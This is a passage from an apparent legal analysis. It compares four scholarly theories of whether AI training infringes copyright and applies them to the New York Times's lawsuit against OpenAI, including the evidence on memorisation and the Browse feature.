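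Unlike Grimmelmann's accidental rule, fair learning would also apply to people. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, an appeals court held that company scientists infringed by photocopying journal articles for their files and laboratories. Lemley and Casey think the copying was plausibly fair, because the scientists wanted the data and graphs, not the prose. They would also protect news organisations that show the only footage of a historic event, since viewers care about what happened, not the camera angle. Bracha's exemption would probably not reach these uses, because people look at the copies.

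### Does training use expression?

All these defences of training depend to some degree on the claim that a model does not use a work's expression. Brauneis argues that this claim seems stronger than it is because its supporters use "expression" in three senses. The first, which he calls constitutive expression, is the expressive choices an author makes. He gives the example of George Saunders's story *Fox 8*, in which the fox narrator writes about a "Super Fare Deel" with chickens, and each misspelling is a choice by Saunders. The second, actionable expression, is a combination of choices complex enough that copying it would make another work infringe. The third, felt expression, is a person's reaction to reading the story.

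Brauneis argues that training plainly uses expression in the first sense, although OpenAI and Bloomberg have told courts that their models learn facts, vocabulary and grammar. Developers want models that write and draw in appealing ways, so they train them on works in many styles. Stability AI trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on pictures from the LAION datasets, which pair images with captions. Brauneis found that the captions include terms for colour, texture and artistic movements, and the names of thousands of artists, many still working. Apart from articles and prepositions, the most common word in one of these datasets was "stock", as in stock images, which the generator is likely to replace.

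In answer to Sag's example, he also looked at pictures of cups, including paintings, whimsical illustrations and a sketch of a castle with a cup-shaped moat but no cup. A developer that wanted only a generic cup would have no reason to keep these. This is good evidence that developers of image generators value artists' choices, and it most weakens Lemley and Casey's defence, because that defence depends on what the copier wants. Lemley and Casey concede in a footnote that even a stop-sign detector benefits from photographs taken in varied light and from different angles.

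It weakens Bracha's argument less. As Brauneis acknowledges, copyright law treats a single expressive choice as an unprotected idea. The film in *Nichols* used several of the playwright's choices about plot and characters without infringing. A model that learns how thousands of artists use colour may likewise take nothing that any one of them could protect. But the training file still contains each picture in full, so Bracha must also rely on the fact that no one looks at the file.

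Brauneis accepts that this fact distinguishes machines from people, who cannot study a novel without reacting to it, but he denies that it should matter in law. Authors' works both educate and entertain, and in his view copyright protects their value for both purposes. A rule that exempts learning only when the learner feels nothing would put human authors at a disadvantage. Brauneis also doubts that training is equivalent to reading, because computers exceed the human limits that copyright's exclusive rights are based on, and because they cannot remember or act on a feeling about a book.

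Lemley and Casey could answer the charge of unfairness by saying that they would give people the same right to learn. In practice, that right would help a novelist less than a developer, because someone who copies novels to study them will usually enjoy them too, and the copies replace sales in the core market. Brauneis and Bracha disagree about whether an author's exclusive right covers what a work can teach or only the experience of its expression.

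The U.S. Copyright Office addressed the same premise in the third part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, released in pre-publication form in May 2025. It rejected the view that training is inherently non-expressive, because language models absorb how authors choose and arrange words across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents. It also rejected the comparison with human learning, reasoning that people retain only imperfect impressions of what they read, while a developer makes perfect copies that a computer can analyse almost instantly.

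Yet the Office concluded that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied dataset will often be transformative, and that fair use will protect some training but not all. It also accepted market dilution as a possible harm under the fourth factor. Its views do not bind courts, but they suggest an advantage of fair use that Bracha does not consider. A judge who decides that training does use expression can still find the use fair because its purpose is new. Under Bracha's approach, the same finding would remove his main ground for ending the claim early, and the developer would have to rely on merger or fair use.

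The table compares the four positions on a claim over training copies. Entries marked "implied" follow from an author's argument, but the author does not state them.

| | Where the claim ends | Who bears the burden | Does competition from new, non-infringing works matter? | What defeats the protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracha | At filtering, before fair use | The author, who must show that the developer took protected expression | No | Using the copies to give people access to the expression |
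| Grimmelmann | At fair use, as courts have applied it | The developer | Not settled for works a model generates | People reading the copies, or a system that serves human readers (implied) |
| Sag | At fair use, as non-expressive use | The developer | No, unless outputs communicate original expression (implied) | Memorisation that leads to substantially similar outputs |
| Lemley and Casey | At fair use, with a presumption on the first factor | The developer, helped by that presumption | Yes, if the use directly interferes with the work's core market | Possibly, training to capture expression for outputs that replace the artist's work |

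## Applying the four positions to New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, three months after the Authors Guild had sued OpenAI on behalf of novelists. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that the federal courts combined a dozen such cases in April 2025 and sent them to Judge Stein in Manhattan. In an opinion that month, he let the main claims continue but held that two works are not substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas.

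The federal government filed its statement supporting OpenAI on 1 September 2026. Three days later, OpenAI, Microsoft and five news publishers each moved for summary judgment, which would let Stein decide the main questions without a trial. According to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), the two sides in the book authors' case finished their written arguments in November, and the court had not yet scheduled a hearing. In *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* (2026), Sag expects the litigation to produce the first ruling on AI training from a court in the Second Circuit, and the first anywhere on claims by news publishers.

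### The arguments before the judge

OpenAI starts close to Bracha's premise but doesn't draw his conclusion. In its brief against the publishers, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), it begins by observing that nobody owns facts, language, grammar or style, but uses the point only to support fair use. It argues that the purpose of training was to learn patterns and facts, that the articles are mostly factual, and that publishers can't complain of losing readers who only wanted the facts. Microsoft (2026) takes the same approach in the authors' case, where its first heading describes training as "Fair Use As A Matter Of Law". The Department of Justice also addresses only fair use.

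Judges rarely decide a case on a ground that neither side has raised, so Stein will probably not rule on whether a training copy takes protected expression. OpenAI's choice to rely on fair use instead is understandable, since two California judges had accepted that defence in 2025.

In *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Kang (2026) counts 56 friend-of-the-court briefs, of which 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 support the defendants and eight support neither. At least 44 discuss market dilution. Sag filed one of the neutral briefs, though he argues in it that training is highly transformative, and OpenAI has quoted it alongside briefs from its supporters. Sprigman, who reviewed Bracha's article, joined another neutral brief. Edward Lee and Rebecca Tushnet, two law professors who support OpenAI's position on training, had already cited *Fair Learning* in April,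 in a brief for Anthropic in a suit by music publishers (Copyright Law Professors, 2026).

Sag has publicly stated his views on the case, and Grimmelmann has written about one part of it. The results below for Bracha, and for Lemley and Casey, follow from their articles rather than from statements about this lawsuit.

### Copying an article for training

Suppose the Times publishes a long article about Gustavo Dudamel's appointment as music director of the New York Philharmonic, a fact OpenAI uses as an example in its brief. OpenAI's software finds the page in a public index of billions of webpages compiled by the non-profit Common Crawl, or in one of OpenAI's own datasets. It strips out the code that controls the page's appearance and keeps the text for training.

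Bracha would reject the claim over this copy at the filtering step, and the other three would go on to consider fair use. Lemley and Casey would presume that the first factor favours OpenAI, because the company wants the language and the facts and has no particular interest in how this reporter described Dudamel. Sag has told the court that the first factor strongly favours the defendants.

The Times has a better chance on the fourth factor. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the newspaper argues in its motion that OpenAI and Microsoft copied its work to build commercial substitutes. OpenAI responds with a study of individual users' browsing by Avi Goldfarb, an economist it retained, who found that people who started using ChatGPT did not visit the publishers' sites any less. It adds that the Times has more subscribers than ever, and that more than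 95 per cent of the Times articles in the suit appeared before OpenAI existed. Two-thirds of them date from before 1981.

Goldfarb's study is the most useful of this evidence because it covers what people did after they began using ChatGPT. The subscriber figures are weaker evidence because people subscribe to the Times for today's news, recipes and puzzles, so a record year doesn't show whether a chatbot has reduced demand for an article from 1978. Lemley and Casey would need to resolve whether demand fell if the alleged harm reached the newspaper's core market, but Bracha would not consider that question.

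The publishers could also claim lost licence fees. Sag replies, much as Lemley and Casey did, that licensing text from the whole internet is "literally impossible". This is a weak answer to these plaintiffs, because five publishers own the articles in the suit and OpenAI could have found all of them. Sag also argues that courts do not recognise a right to charge for transformative uses. This answer is stronger, but it works only if Stein first agrees that training is transformative.

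### Keeping the file

OpenAI might keep the Dudamel article after training ends. Bracha's argument would still cover the copy if the company kept it only to train the next model, but not if staff could open it as part of a reference library.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a California case that raised a similar issue, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. The ruling on the library fits Bracha's distinction fairly well, because the library was meant to serve purposes beyond training. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argues that courts should not treat the acquisition of training material as a distinct use. He would ask, under the fourth factor, whether the developer bypassed a real market for lawful access. That question matters more to the novelists, some of whose books came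 from pirate sites, than to the Times, whose pages OpenAI mostly collected from the open web.

### Text that stays in the weights

The model itself may also contain some of the article. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Grimmelmann and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper start from the Times's allegation that OpenAI's models memorised its work. They argue that a model that has memorised a text is legally a copy of it, because someone can reconstruct a near-exact version of a substantial part from the weights. Since memorisation happens during training, on their view the copy exists before any user types a prompt, even if a filter later blocks the output. The developer could still argue that this copy is fair use.

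Lemley co-wrote a 2025 study, led by Cooper, that tried to extract books from models whose weights are public. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. An average across works can therefore be a poor guide to how much of any one work a model has memorised.

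Sag accepts that the total amount of memorised text may be large, since "0.001% of trillions of tokens is still a big number", but thinks it mostly irrelevant to fair use unless models ordinarily reproduce protected text. Bracha's reasoning suggests a similar conclusion, since a passage that no user will ever retrieve resembles his poem on the far side of the moon. But many memorised passages will fall between that extreme and text that users can easily retrieve, and his test sets no threshold.

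### How much OpenAI's models repeat

In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, as Law360 reported. In its brief, OpenAI gives these results from experts on both sides:

| Test | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search of 20 million conversations for the publishers' articles | OpenAI's expert | 24 verbatim repetitions, or 0.00012 per cent |
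| Analyses of how often ChatGPT repeats the articles | The publishers' experts | Between 0.000002 and 0.00011 per cent |
| Prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles | OpenAI's expert | No repetition in more than 68,000 outputs |
| More than 9,400 prompts meant to force repetition of 19 articles | OpenAI's expert | On average, 2.3 per cent of the text |
| More than 250 million prompts meant to force repetition, some to models the public cannot use | Experts for the Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis | Part of the text of fewer than 2.6 per cent of the articles; on average, under 4.4 per cent of each |

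This section gives the publishers' results as their opponent reports them. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026), redactions hide much of what each side considers its strongest material. The publishers prefer to cite the number of articles they accuse OpenAI of taking, 10.8 million.

As in the authors' suit, the search of conversations measures ordinary use, while the forced tests come closer to measuring what the models retain. The rate per conversation is low, but by OpenAI's own figure, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 repetitions of these publishers' work. The longest passages the experts found in real use, though, were 29 and 43 words.

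The percentages from the forced tests can also mislead, because 2.6 per cent of 10.8 million is about 280,000 articles. That number is a maximum, since the figure covers only three of the publishers and OpenAI gives it as an upper limit. An average of 4.4 per cent could also include some articles that were reproduced almost in full.

The rate per conversation matters most to Sag, who judges a model by its outputs "under realistic conditions", and to Lemley and Casey, who ask whether a use interferes with the work's core market. OpenAI relies on this rate for the same reason. It also compares the 4.4 per cent with *Google Books*, where the plaintiffs lost even though their researchers extracted 16 per cent of a book from Google's snippets. The share of works recovered matters most for Cooper and Grimmelmann's argument that the weights are a copy. Neither number affects Bracha's conclusion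 about the training copy, though both would be evidence in a separate claim over the weights or the outputs.

### Facts and sentences in ChatGPT's answers

If a user asks who leads the New York Philharmonic and ChatGPT names Dudamel, the result is the same under all four positions because the Times does not own that fact. Stein's 2025 opinion supports OpenAI on this point. A summary that closely followed a Times article's structure and borrowed its descriptions would be a harder case, because a court might still find protected expression after filtering out the unprotected elements.

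Sag makes one concession that helps the Times. He writes that using extracted information to create a direct substitute for a particular source could weaken the incentive to produce that source. He calls this indirect expressive substitution and thinks a court could weigh it under the fourth factor. Under his earlier articles, a court would have less room to consider harm from outputs that copy no expression, and under Bracha's argument it would have none.

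When ChatGPT prints the reporter's own sentences, all four agree that the Times may have a claim over the output. They differ over whether the output also counts against the training. The Department of Justice and Bracha would judge the two separately. In an early comment on the government's statement, Sag (2026) agrees with most of it but finds this part "a little bit too categorical". He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces new stories full of J.K. Rowling's characters and plots. He thinks it would be artificial to ignore those stories when judging why the developer copied the novels.

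The example is extreme, and Sag says that fragments forced out of ChatGPT under abnormal conditions do not make its training any less transformative. Lee (2025) made a similar point to the Senate, warning that training might not be fair if a model routinely regurgitates protected text. He noted that the authors who sued Anthropic and Meta had not shown any infringing outputs. The Times alleges such outputs, so Stein may have to decide how much repetition is too much. OpenAI's 24 instances in 20 million conversations are very far from Sag's example.

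### Fetching the article live

ChatGPT can also look up the Dudamel article on the day it appears, through a feature OpenAI calls Browse. The model turns the user's question into a search query, receives short snippets from Microsoft's Bing and chooses which pages to open. It then takes excerpts from those pages and writes an answer with links. OpenAI reports that in more than 96 per cent of the instances the publishers complain about, it received only the snippet and never requested the page.

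OpenAI defends Browse partly by citing *Sega*, in which Accolade copied protected code to get at unprotected information. OpenAI argues that Browse similarly copies pages to get at facts. The comparison holds for the copying itself, since software can't extract anything from a page without first copying it. It is less convincing for how the extracted material is used. Accolade used what it learned to write different games, which a customer might buy in addition to Sega's. An answer from Browse may satisfy a reader who would otherwise have opened the article. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which supports the plaintiffs, also argues that the reverse engineering cases are distinguishable.

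OpenAI's reply that the articles are old news doesn't help it here, because Browse is meant to find current information. Its second defence is that the Times consented. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors to stay away, and OpenAI contends that the Times waited nearly a year before blocking Browse. If Stein accepts that the Times gave an implied licence by waiting, he doesn't have to choose among the four theories for copies made during that period.

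Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, considers training probably fair, but not Browse, in which ChatGPT fetches pages and reproduces them in its answers. The four positions largely support the same distinction. Bracha's exemption would cover the excerpts if only facts reached the user, but he would have to examine the answers to know. Grimmelmann's closest precedent is Meltwater, because people read what that news-alert service delivered. Meltwater lost in the same federal district. Lemley and Casey would approve of extracting facts, but their exception for the core market would be hardest to avoid here. Sag's indirect expressive substitution also fits Browse better than training, because the answer draws on a particular article that the reader might have paid for.

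### Is fair use as unpredictable as Bracha warned?

Two rulings from June 2025, by judges of the same California court, give Bracha some support. In *Bartz*, Alsup called training on books "transformative — spectacularly so" and rejected the idea that competition from new, non-infringing works could count as harm. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found the use highly transformative and ruled for Meta. But according to the Copyright Society's (2025) summary, he thought developers would probably lose later cases over market dilution if authors brought better evidence. The judges also treated piracy differently. Anthropic lost on its pirated library, while Meta won although it too had obtained books from pirate sites. *Training on Trial* (2026) connects Anthropic's loss to one of the largest settlements in the field.

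A developer who read both opinions would know that training is probably transformative, but not whether the developer would win. The government has asked Stein to reject Chhabria's dilution theory. According to Sag, its lawyers point out that Joan Didion, as a teenager, typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. They suggest that if dilution were a copyright harm, she would have owed Hemingway money whenever she published. The example is a good argument against dilution in general, but Didion was one writer, and Chhabria was concerned about the volume of writing a model can produce.

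The third ruling went against the developer. ROSS Intelligence, a small start-up, trained a legal search engine on memos that incorporated headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database. According to *Juelsgaard Clinic Urges Court to Protect Innovation in Legal Search* (2025), users never saw the headnotes, because the search engine returned only text from judges' opinions. Based on Grimmelmann's description of the earlier cases, this should have been a strong argument for fair use. But according to a November survey of the cases by The Rio Times, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held in September 2026 that the use was not fair, while distinguishing ROSS's tool from generative AI.

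ROSS's loss is understandable, since it was building a direct rival to Westlaw. But the case took more than six years, and it illustrates Bracha's complaint about cost better than either California ruling does, because Anthropic and Meta could afford to litigate.

It is less clear that his rule would have protected ROSS from liability. An outside company wrote the memos, and if its staff read the headnotes and copied them into text for training, people had used the expression before any machine did. The parties also disputed whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright protection. LawNext's *Film studios, news media and even competitor LexisNexis* (2025) reports that the briefs supporting Thomson Reuters addressed this question alongside fair use. That dispute was about subject matter and, like the one over Java, went to an appeals court.

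The Third Circuit's decision does not bind Judge Stein. It helps the Times more with its claims about Browse than with its claims about training, because a service that answers questions about today's news competes for the newspaper's readers, much as ROSS competed for Westlaw's customers.
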